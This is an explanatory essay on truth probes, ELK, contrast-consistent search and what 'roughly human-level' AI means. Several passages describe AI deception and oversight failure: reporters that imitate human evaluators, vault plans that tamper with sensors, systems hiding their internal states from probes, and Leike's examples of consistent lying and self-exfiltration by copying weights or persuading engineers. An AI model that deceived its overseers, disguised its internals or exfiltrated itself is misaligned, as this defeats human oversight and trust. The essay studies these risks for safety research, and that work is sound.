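# Uneven AI Capabilities and the Assumption of Roughly Human-Level Systems

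## What is a truth probe, and why would it matter whether AI is roughly human-level?

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads an AI model's internal activity and estimates whether the model represents a given statement as true. AI safety researchers want truth probes because a model's answers can be false for reasons other than ignorance. A model can learn common misconceptions from human text, and training on human approval rewards answers that merely look right to raters. A reliable probe would let people compare a model's answers with what it represents as true.

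No existing truth probe is guaranteed to work. Some researchers hope this will matter little for early transformative AI, the first systems that can drastically speed up research or the economy. They expect those systems to be roughly human-level, with abilities close to a capable person's, and think imperfect tools will be good enough for such systems. But actual AI systems outperform human experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so it is unclear what "roughly human-level" would mean for them or how much it should reassure us.

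### Latent knowledge and the diamond in the vault

The standard statement of the problem behind truth probes is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally about the world, whether or not its answers reveal it.

The example is a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices that protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the devices, so an AI system does it. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

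Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop the thief. Another might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone. In a simpler version from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The footage looks fine, so the plan gets a high rating and nothing steers the search away from it.

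Yet the predictor correctly predicted that the camera would still show a diamond at the end of such a sequence, so it had to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The missing fact is also simple, since people can ask whether the diamond is in the room without a theory of machine minds. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any number of them. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They would rather get the answer from the predictor.

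### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

That requires a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor that shares its calculations and answers questions in human terms. The obvious way to train one is on cases that people can check. A weak AI runs the vault, so clumsily that any tampering is easy to see. People label what happened and train the reporter until its answers match the labels. They then use it on cases they cannot judge, hoping that it will still answer honestly.

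Christiano and colleagues worry that two very different reporters would pass the same training. To make the difference precise, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The predictor's variables might record what is present at every point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

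The direct translator is a reporter that answers with what the model itself believes. It finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator is a reporter that answers with what a human evaluator would conclude from seeing the actions and the footage, without using the predictor's knowledge of the room.

In the training cases people know what happened, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss, the numerical penalty for wrong answers that training reduces. Adding more cases of this kind does not help, because people can judge those too. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and scores well, while the direct translator is penalized for being right. The two reporters give different answers only when tampering escapes human notice, and in those cases the human simulator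 reports that the diamond is safe.

### What a worst-case solution demands

ARC looked for a worst-case solution, a method for eliciting latent knowledge that works whatever the model's internal structure. Christiano and colleagues describe the search as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible model, however unlikely, for which the proposal yields a bad reporter. One convincing case is enough to reject the proposal. The breaker must show that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, and that the model understood the question and knew the answer was wrong. The builder's method may use only a little more computation than training the same system without it.

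Several rounds of the game show how hard it is to win. Suppose a trusted person runs the vault, deliberately fools the other observers, and then supplies the true labels. A reporter that imitates the observers now fails in training. A reporter that imitates the best reasoning any human could do from the same footage passes, but it will still miss an attack that exploits physics unknown to people. AI assistants could teach people more physics. But gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's internal numbers that produced the predictor, may build knowledge into a network with fewer resources than any process that gives people the same understanding. If so, people can't keep up within the budget.

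Another approach is to penalise complex reporters. The direct translator only has to look up what the predictor has already computed, whereas the human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, so the penalty ought to favour the direct translator, which is honest. The breaker replies by enlarging the predictor. The direct translator then needs a larger dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, while the human simulator stays the same size, so at some point the penalty favours the human simulator. A penalty on computing time fared better, and Christiano and colleagues left open that it could work with cleverly chosen training cases.

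The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. As of 2026, nobody has a worst-case solution. ARC now hopes to find one by explaining mechanically why networks behave as they do. One optional part of the plan is a detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, executive director Paul Christiano gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

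*A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes the worst wherever success would depend on unknown facts about future systems, instead of extrapolating from present ones. ARC acknowledges that this approach may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. It accepts that limitation because of a concern Christiano and colleagues raised in 2021, that a method which works on human-level systems might break down soon afterwards, as systems become superhuman "in key domains", and leave no time to develop another. A system can surpass human experts in a key domain long before it surpasses them in general.

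### How a truth probe works

Researchers develop probes using existing networks. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who used them on image-recognition networks. It traces the use of probes on the truth of statements in language models to Azaria and Mitchell in 2023.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). To make a truth probe, a researcher first collects statements that are indisputably true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false, and true ones about the meanings of Spanish words. The researcher runs each statement through the model and saves the activations at one layer, usually at the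 end of the sentence, when the model has processed the whole claim. Each statement is then a point in a space of many dimensions, labeled "true" or "false".

The researcher then fits a linear classifier, using a standard procedure such as logistic regression to find the flat boundary that best separates the true points from the false ones. The procedure returns one weight for each activation. To judge a new statement, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the activations resemble those of the true statements. The researcher tests the probe on statements kept out of the fitting. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) holds out 30% of its statements for this test.

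Marks and Tegmark also tried a recipe that needs no fitting at all. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The vector θ points from "false" to "true", and a statement's score depends on how far its activations lie along θ. This probe classified about as well as logistic regression, but its direction had more effect on the model's behaviour. When Marks and Tegmark altered activations along such directions, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model uses the direction, since a classifier can exploit a pattern that the model never uses.

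They also used an experiment to choose where to read the activations. They gave a model a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced the activations at one position and layer with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true". Swaps at the end of the statement, including the full stop, were among those that had a strong effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers in every model and dataset tested.

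Truth probes score well on easy material. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that read layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and sorted unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one mechanism by which a model that predicts text could come to separate true from false. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model can better predict the next words if it registers which kind of text it is reading. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later, over a much longer stretch of training, came to separate true from false along a line. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models were consistent with this pattern. The mechanism leaves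 open whether the truth-like signal follows the facts or what writers of reliable text believe to be the facts.

The same doubt applies to the probe's training. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth in its training data. For instance, Paris and France are closely associated, so a probe that detects close association will do well on "The city of Paris is in France" but badly on "The city of Paris is not in France". Adding negated statements to the training data removes that particular confusion.

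Human belief is a harder correlate of truth to remove. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a human evaluator by itself, but a language model trained on human writing probably already represents what people would say. A probe fitted to human labels could read that representation instead of truth. Like the human simulator, it would track what people believe, so it would look perfect on every statement that people label correctly.

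### Contrast-consistent search

If human labels are part of the problem, one option is a method that doesn't use them, such as contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They studied the problem ARC had posed, but empirically in current models rather than in the worst case. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be. The method relies on this property of truth, which few other features share.

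Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question, write one text in which the answer is "Yes" and another in which it is "No". These two texts form a contrast pair. Run both through the model and save the activations. The most obvious difference between the two is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which is of no interest, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and do likewise for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true: p⁺ for the "Yes" version, p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the following quantity, averaged over all pairs:

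(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Answering 0.5 to everything would satisfy this term but be useless. The second term rules that out by penalizing low confidence. It is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

A probe that gives 0.9 to one version of a statement and 0.1 to the other has a loss of 0.01. A probe that gives 0.5 to both satisfies the first term but has a loss of 0.25. A probe that calls both versions false, giving 0 to each, satisfies the second term but has a loss of 1. Swapping the two values doesn't change the loss, so 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01. Training can therefore separate true statements from false ones without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues handled this by scoring each test set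 under both possible labellings and keeping the better result, which reintroduces a small amount of labelled information. They also describe a way to identify the true group without labels, in principle, by using statements joined with "and".

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten datasets, using six models that are now small and old. On the five models that had not already trained on most of the test tasks, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe with access to the labels reached 83.7%. The unsupervised method thus closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' direct answers and the labelled probe.

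In a test closer to the probe's purpose, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to tempt the model into continuing the pattern. For one model, UnifiedQA, accuracy under direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy held steady, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. They caution in a footnote that correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have confused the model more than the falsehoods did. They did not test the probe on a model that was actively lying.

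Training a probe without labels removes one way it could become a human simulator, but another remains. People who accept a statement usually reject its negation, so a probe that tracks what people would say satisfies the formula about as well as one that tracks what is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the broader point that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference between the two texts may have nothing to do with knowledge. Burns and colleagues add that the model must be able to judge whether the statement is true, and must actually do so as it reads.

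### The bootstrapping argument

Researchers therefore have a demanding standard that no method meets, and some cheap methods that work fairly well on simple statements and may be tracking the wrong thing. The bootstrapping argument is a case for going ahead with the cheap methods. In numbered form it runs:

1. The first transformative AI systems will be roughly human-level.
2. Imperfect truth probes are reliable enough on roughly human-level systems.
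3. Systems kept honest in this way can help researchers find methods that work on stronger systems.

So nobody needs a worst-case solution before the first transformative systems arrive.

This is a reconstruction. The argument circulates in several versions, and its holders do not all mean the same thing by "human-level".

Premise 3 has its own difficulties. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects AI help to be real but limited, because conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" and people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar territory quickly enough to trust them. In an August 2026 post on its research blog, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. The post cites Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks because flawed human judgement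 fails to catch their errors. If so, AI assistance would be hard to check on the problem that the first generation is meant to help solve. An honest assistant would ease this difficulty, but having one depends on premise 2.

Premise 2 depends on premise 1 in two ways. First, if a competent person could check everything a system represents about the world, then a probe that tracks human opinion and a probe that tracks the model's own beliefs will differ only where one of the two is mistaken, and people can find out which. Second, developers can then measure a probe's error rate on the same kinds of questions the system will face in use. Neither holds for questions on which the model's knowledge exceeds that of anyone who could check it, and experiments will have to determine how well a probe can track the model's beliefs on such questions.

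Premise 1 and the step from it to premise 2 therefore need testing. A system might be human-level on average, or in most of its work, and still know things about one subject that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the vault that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory, under conditions that look harmless to a human observer. A vault system could know that fact even if it were no better than a competent guard at everything else.

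## Who relies on the assumption, and what do they mean by it?

Most people who write about roughly human-level AI want to use it for AI safety work, and few of them define the term. They usually mean a system that can do a safety researcher's job about as well as a good researcher can. This standard concerns the system's output, so premise 1 of the bootstrapping argument could be true in this sense and still give little support to premise 2.

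### Reading the minds of human-like systems

Holden Karnofsky came closest to stating the whole argument. His 2022 essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on his blog Cold Takes while he sat on ARC's board, set out several hopes for AI safety. One was "digital neuroscience", or reading an AI system's internal workings, which he said included much of the research on eliciting latent knowledge. He gave researchers about an even chance of achieving "basic mind-reading" in time if transformative AI was less than a decade away. They could then detect, for example, a system whose internal beliefs contradicted its statements.

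Karnofsky worried that a system might learn to disguise its own internals. If developers shut down or retrain every system that looks dishonest on the inside, they may select for systems that only look honest. He guessed that this kind of disguise is much harder than ordinary deception, but took the risk seriously for systems far beyond human ability. Such systems might also think in concepts that people could not grasp even after centuries of effort. Methods that had kept "human-like" systems honest could then fail without anyone noticing.

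In 2023 Karnofsky argued that the level of "human-level-ish" systems matters because training a model on its own internal states risks teaching it to hide them. Hiding them may be too hard for a human-level-ish system, so an imperfect method could be enough to get started. He could easily imagine a descendant of contrast-consistent search working well enough. He was describing how the world might get through with luck, and he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% if the safety field hardly grew.

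This version of the assumption requires that the system be unable to control what its own activations reveal, whatever its level at chemistry or programming. It also helps if the system thinks in concepts that people share, but this is separate from how skilled it is. A chess program of amateur strength may choose its moves in a way no amateur would, and a model trained on human writing may use familiar concepts with more than human skill. A probe can also give a wrong reading when the system disguises nothing, because the probe may be tracking what people believe.

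Collin Burns, first author of the paper on contrast-consistent search, used the term differently in 2022 when he explained how the method might extend to stronger models. He placed language models on a single scale, from OpenAI's GPT-3 to a future "GPT-n". In his view, GPT-3 was at most human-level, so human feedback was more or less enough to train it well. GPT-n might be very superhuman, and then human feedback would probably not be enough. For instance, a model trained to predict news articles from their dates might become good at predicting future articles, and people would have no way to grade what it had learned.

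Burns wanted a method that would work at every level of capability, so he did not need the first powerful systems to be human-level. But he placed the human level at the point where human supervision stops being enough, which ties the term to what people can check. The weakness of this approach is that it uses a single scale of capability, and a model that people can still supervise in plumbing but no longer in biochemistry has no single place on it.

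### The automated researcher

The phrase "roughly human-level" comes from OpenAI, whose *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The team had four years and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then to work out how to control AI much smarter than people.

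Instead of solving that problem directly, the team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. To check that this first researcher was trustworthy, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and "problematic internals". A truth probe would be one tool for that search. OpenAI did not say what made a researcher roughly human-level, but it conceded in a footnote that other assumptions might fail as systems improved, including that models cannot detect and undermine their own supervision.

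Leike explained what he had in mind in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, published as *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He described handing over alignment research to AI one type of task at a time. The AI would be vastly better than people at some tasks and significantly worse at others, and people would concentrate on whatever it could not yet do. To get a lot of work out of the system, he wanted it to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks.

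The reason for such high figures is easy to work out. Suppose that all tasks take people equally long, and that tasks done by AI cost people no time at all. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, a project takes people only 1 − *f* of the time it used to, so the same staff can finish

1 / (1 − *f*)

times as many projects. That comes to 10 times as many when AI does 90% of the work, 100 times at 99%, and 1,000 times at 99.9%. A system that is superb at 90% of the job and useless at the rest can therefore raise output at most tenfold, however good it gets at the part it already does. For Leike's purpose, "human-level" is mostly a matter of how much of the job the system covers.

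Human level also refers to the ability of a single copy. Leike summed up the goal to Filan as aligning something "as smart as you, and then you run that a lot". He spoke of millions of virtual workers who might do thousands of years' worth of research every week, far more than people could read. Reviewers could still check a random sample. As long as the system cannot tell which items they will pick, the error rate in the sample is a fair guide to the error rate in the rest. Oversight can therefore still work at this volume, provided that reviewers can judge whichever items they draw.

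Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defined the target more strictly. He used the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), taken from an earlier essay by Leike, to mean AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. This definition sets no upper limit on capability, and Carlsmith notes that a superintelligence would qualify.

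Carlsmith argues for aiming for an alignment MVP first. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people can build an aligned superintelligence, they can build an alignment MVP first and use its help. This doesn't show that an alignment MVP would be much easier to build. That depends on whether systems well short of superintelligence will also qualify and be easier to make safe. Carlsmith thinks they will, but grants that others may disagree.

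The standard of a top human expert can be hard to apply because alignment researchers disagree about which research is good. Carlsmith asks whose judgement should settle what counts as top-level work, and his answer depends on the kind of research. Some research aims to improve a measurable quantity, such as how often a model cheats on a task, and some makes predictions that experiments can test. Conceptual research, such as describing new ways an AI system could go wrong, has to be judged mainly by thinking and arguing, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. "As good as a top expert" therefore has a fairly clear meaning for an experiment on model behaviour but a much vaguer one for a theory of agency.

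Carlsmith also explains why probes would still be needed if AI output were human-level. Researchers judge each other's work through ordinary review, but they usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest research. They may lack that evidence about an AI system, so review alone may not be enough. A reliable way of reading the system's beliefs would supply part of the missing evidence.

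By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes the goal as a model "as good as us at alignment research" that people trust even more than themselves to do it well. He argues that people could oversee a human-level automated researcher because alignment research is their own field, so they will be able to read and understand what it is doing. He also describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman and people could still understand their outputs.

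Leike thought such a researcher was close. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code and could run standard experiments mostly without help. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models had also passed the Anthropic alignment team's interview on research ideas. They did less well on tasks with no clear measure of success. Anthropic had worked on supervising such tasks for much of 2025 without much progress, and Leike worried that research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, might be hard to automate.

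He suggests that models with poor taste could try many things that a person with better taste would skip, then filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones. Chess programs overtook grandmasters in a similar way, by examining vastly more positions at a time when grandmasters probably still had the better feel for the game. A system that reaches human-level output this way has a very different set of skills from the person it replaces. Equal output may be the result of superhuman skills making up for subhuman ones, so it doesn't imply a human profile.

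### Filan's question and Leike's answer

In the 2023 interview, Filan challenged the term "human-level" directly, remarking that AI systems are seldom exactly human-level at anything. His example was GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which knew more facts than almost anyone but was worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. He asked how much the "human-level" qualifier mattered, and whether it would be a problem or an advantage if the automated researcher turned out to be superhuman at some of its tasks.

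Leike replied that the question is how risky it is to run the system on alignment research. Knowing a lot of facts, he said, "isn't particularly scary". He worried that a system doing almost all of the research, with nobody able to look at everything it did, might lie to people or take an opportunity to seize power. The relevant comparison is therefore between the skills needed for useful research and the skills needed for deception or escape.

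Leike gave examples of dangerous skills. A model might tell lies that stay consistent under questioning, or pretend to believe one thing while believing another. It might also break through security, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and copy them elsewhere on the internet, or persuade an engineer to do this for it, which Leike calls self-exfiltration. He proposed measuring how good models are at these things and how much they help with alignment research, then comparing the two. Filan asked whether the idea was that models should not be too good at the scary tasks, and Leike agreed.

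Filan then raised a harder version of the objection. A good alignment researcher has to be clever and creative, plan towards a goal, learn about the world, and think very well about how AI systems can go wrong. That combination might be dangerous in itself. If people have to make such a system safe before it can help them, it is unclear what would be left for it to solve.

Leike called this "an empirical question", because it is hard to predict the order in which skills will appear as models grow. He was hopeful, partly because he thought models were already creative, having been trained on so much of what people have produced. He also thought they would not need long-term goals, because people could give them small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results.

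Filan doubted that this was compatible with automating 99.9% of the work, since deciding what to do next requires some grasp of where the whole project is going. Leike replied that people could describe the larger goal in the model's instructions and reward it for suggestions that looked good to them at the time. They would never have to train the model on the outcome of a four-year plan. He accepted that it might be less capable as a result. An automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete in a market, so its developers can tolerate some inefficiency.

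Leike largely concedes that a "human-level" system would not match humans in every skill. He had described the uneven skills of AI systems before Filan brought them up, and he did not claim that the automated researcher would be different. He argues instead that systems will become useful enough to do most alignment research before they become good enough at deception and escape to make using them too dangerous. A system with very uneven skills could meet this condition, and the unevenness might even help. One of Karnofsky's hopes in Cold Takes was that developers could build systems that help with alignment research but understand too little human psychology to manipulate anyone.

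The evidence since then on the claim about timing is mixed. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, which is one of the skills that self-exfiltration requires. OpenAI still described a full automated AI researcher as a future goal, with a target of March 2028 according to Fortune (2026). If "useful" means doing nearly the whole job, at least one dangerous skill seems to have come first. But if doing a large part of the job is enough, the usefulness came earlier, since Claude was already writing most of the code for Leike's colleagues in January.

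Carlsmith considers a related worry, that alignment research forces AI systems to think about dangerous subjects such as computer security, game theory and human psychology. He replies that models trained on internet text have already encountered these subjects, and he judges the extra risk worth taking. His reply covers exposure to the subjects, but not how skilled the models will have become at them by the time they can do good research.

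Leike's answer also supports truth probes less well than it supports the safety of his plan. He treats superhuman recall as harmless because facts alone don't let a system deceive anyone or escape. But knowledge that people lack is what makes it hard to tell a direct translator from a human simulator, even if the system has no tendency to deceive and can't copy itself.

Leike described to Filan a way to measure the gap between what a model can recognise and what it reports. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of an answer, such as a piece of code. They train one version of the model to tell the sound answer from the flawed one, and have another version critique the flawed answer. If the trained version detects the flaw far more often than the critiques mention it, the model can recognise problems that it does not report. The test can use tasks that are too hard for people to solve,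 as long as people can be confident that the altered answer is worse.

Filan pointed out that the trained version might learn to detect whatever looks like a flaw to people. Leike thought that people could usually verify why an altered answer was worse, but he admitted that "ground truth" was too strong a term for their judgment. Their disagreement resembles ARC's problem with reporters.

Leike's plan did not depend on truth probes. He told Filan that alignment might well be solved by studying behaviour alone, and that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was neither necessary nor sufficient. He said that reading beliefs from a model's internals might be especially hard, because researchers can never be quite sure whether they have found the best beliefs the model can produce or those of some clever person it is imitating. He wanted to use such methods mainly as an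 independent check that the model had not been trained on. So he accepted premises 1 and 3 of the bootstrapping argument, but held premise 2 only in a loose form, in which several imperfect methods are used to check one another.

### Critics of the term

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. It would rather drop the idea of human-level AI. In *The Problem*, it recommends expecting weak systems to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong ones to fall well outside the human range. MIRI sees no reason for progress to pause near the level of the best human scientists, because computers are much faster than brains and developers can add more hardware. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match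 against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

AI has moved through the human range more slowly in other fields. Home computers could play chess about as well as a strong amateur by 1991, but the best programs did not become reliably better than every human player until some years into the 2000s. This difference in pace is a reason to expect uneven systems. If AI crosses the human level at different times and speeds in different subjects, a general system will at any given moment be above it in some and below it in others. The term "human-equivalent" is misleading because it suggests a human balance of abilities, as though a system that talks about as well as a person must also do arithmetic about as well.

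One can avoid that suggestion by grading a system in one domain at a time, against the people who operate it. At the lowest grade, the system can do nothing that its operators could not do themselves. At higher grades, it first surprises them occasionally while remaining weaker overall, then wins about as often as they do, and then always wins. At the highest grade, human advice no longer improves its play. A system can win every game and still fall short of the highest grade, because it sometimes makes mistakes that a human expert can recognise. People may therefore still catch errors in a domain where the system is superhuman, so a developer needs to know more than whether it has passed the human level.

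Pachocki, who works at a company trying to build these systems, makes the criticism too. He writes that the intelligence produced by current methods is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them. The more abilities it surpasses, the harder it becomes to say how capable it is. One reason he gives is that current training methods tend to improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure.

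His remark about surpassing "enough" abilities applies to each use of AI separately. Speeding up research takes one set of skills, and taking over a computer network takes another. When a system acquires the last skill in a set, it will probably already be much better than people at some of the others, and it may still be worse than people at things outside the set. Being poor at recognising faces, for example, would not stop a system from doing chemistry. The first AI systems able to transform research therefore need never be human-level in any general sense.

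OpenAI has nonetheless kept a goal much like the one it announced in 2023. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, lists among its priorities an automated AI researcher that would help with the alignment problem. Fortune describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Because this goal describes a job, Pachocki can agree with the critics that AI cannot be ranked on a human scale and still say clearly what he wants it to do.

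### Four readings

Much of this disagreement arises because "roughly human-level" can mean at least four things: matching humans in every skill, matching them on average, matching them in the output of a whole job, or having no important ability beyond what people can check. These meanings have very different consequences for truth probes.

None of the people discussed here expects parity in every skill, where a system is about as good as a capable person at each thing it does. GPT-4 did not have it in 2023, and Leike and the critics agree that its successors won't either. Such parity would be a fairly good reason to trust a probe, because a system with no superhuman domain would rarely know anything people could not find out.

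Parity on average allows a system's strengths to offset its weaknesses. Suppose researchers score a system on ten tasks by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average person. A system that scores +3 on five tasks and −3 on the other five averages 0, the same as a system that scores 0 on every task. If human scores follow a bell curve, the uneven system outperforms all but about one person in 740 on each of its five strong tasks. Its failures on the other five don't help people check its answers where it is strong. An average near the human mean is therefore no reason to trust a probe unless the individual scores are close together.

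Most of the plans described here require a system whose output matches a human's across a whole job. Leike wants a model that does alignment research as well as his colleagues do, and OpenAI's goal of a human-level "researcher" is most naturally read the same way. Carlsmith asks for at least this much and allows more. But a standard for output doesn't limit what the system knows. An automated researcher could meet this standard by writing a program as good as any its human colleagues could write, judged by every test they think to run, while knowing of a fault in the computer's chips that will make the program leak data. If the colleagues don't know about the fault and apply a probe that tracks expert opinion to the statement "this program is safe", the probe will classify the statement as true, even though the system knows about the leak.

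The remaining condition is that the system has no important ability beyond what people can check, given time and tools. An ability is "important" here if it concerns questions on which the system's safe use depends. Both of Filan's examples satisfy the condition, since people can look up the facts that GPT-4 recalls from human writing and can catch its bad arithmetic with a calculator. A very fast system can satisfy it too, because reviewers can check samples of its work. The unknown fault in the chips does not satisfy it, nor does any other fact that affects safety but that people cannot establish.

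Of the four, only this one directly supports premise 2, because it lets people check a probe on the questions that matter. The probe may still be inaccurate, but people can find out how inaccurate it is and decide whether to accept the errors. Parity in every skill would help only because it would make this condition likely to hold.

Burns's use of the term comes closest to the assumption, since he drew the line where human supervision stops being enough. Karnofsky instead assumed that the first systems will be unable to disguise their internals. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike connects the two most relevant readings by arguing that people will understand what a human-level automated researcher does because it works in their own field. This is plausible for an experiment that people can read through and repeat, but less convincing when the work draws on a subject, such as computer security,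 in which the system has more expertise than the reviewers. Even in their own field, reviewers can understand every line of a report without learning what relevant information the system had but left out.

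## How uneven are the AI systems of 2026?

Test results can count for or against parity in every skill and parity on average, since both compare a system's scores with people's. Researchers call a system's profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and others, who observed that how hard a task looks to people does not predict whether AI can do it. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning takes a computer relatively little calculation, while basic perception takes a great deal.

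### Scores in human standard deviations

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure jaggedness. Their unit is the human standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores on a task spread around the average. For each task *i*, subtract the average human score μᵢ from the model's score xᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ. If the result lies beyond some limit C, such as 3, replace it with the limit, so that one enormous score cannot swamp the rest. In symbols:

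zᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their mean:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people at everything, and no index can exceed C.

The worked example uses two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. On the AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition for strong high-school students, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the average and would put it in about the top 3% of contestants. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the average and would put it in about the bottom 16%. With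 only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two standardized scores. The table also includes the later Gemini 3 Pro and two invented systems.

| System | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Invented even system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented uneven system | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

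The two invented systems have different index values but the same mean, exactly 0. The uneven one does better than about 98% of people at mathematics and worse than about 98% of them at visual puzzles.

The index can mislead, as the two Gemini models show. It fell from 1.50 for the older model to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model is more even, but it is not more like a person. Its visual reasoning rose past the human average, and its mathematics rose further above it. An average person could have corrected the older model's visual reasoning but has no such advantage over the newer one in either subject. A system three standard deviations above people at everything would have an index of 0. A low index is therefore reassuring to someone who hopes to check a truth probe against human judgement only if the mean is also close to 0.

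Morris and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and leave the measurement of full profiles to later work. Two tasks cannot represent everything a model does, and a longer list would also depend on choices, such as how finely to divide abilities. Psychologists' lists of broad cognitive abilities have ten to twenty entries, while one European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000.

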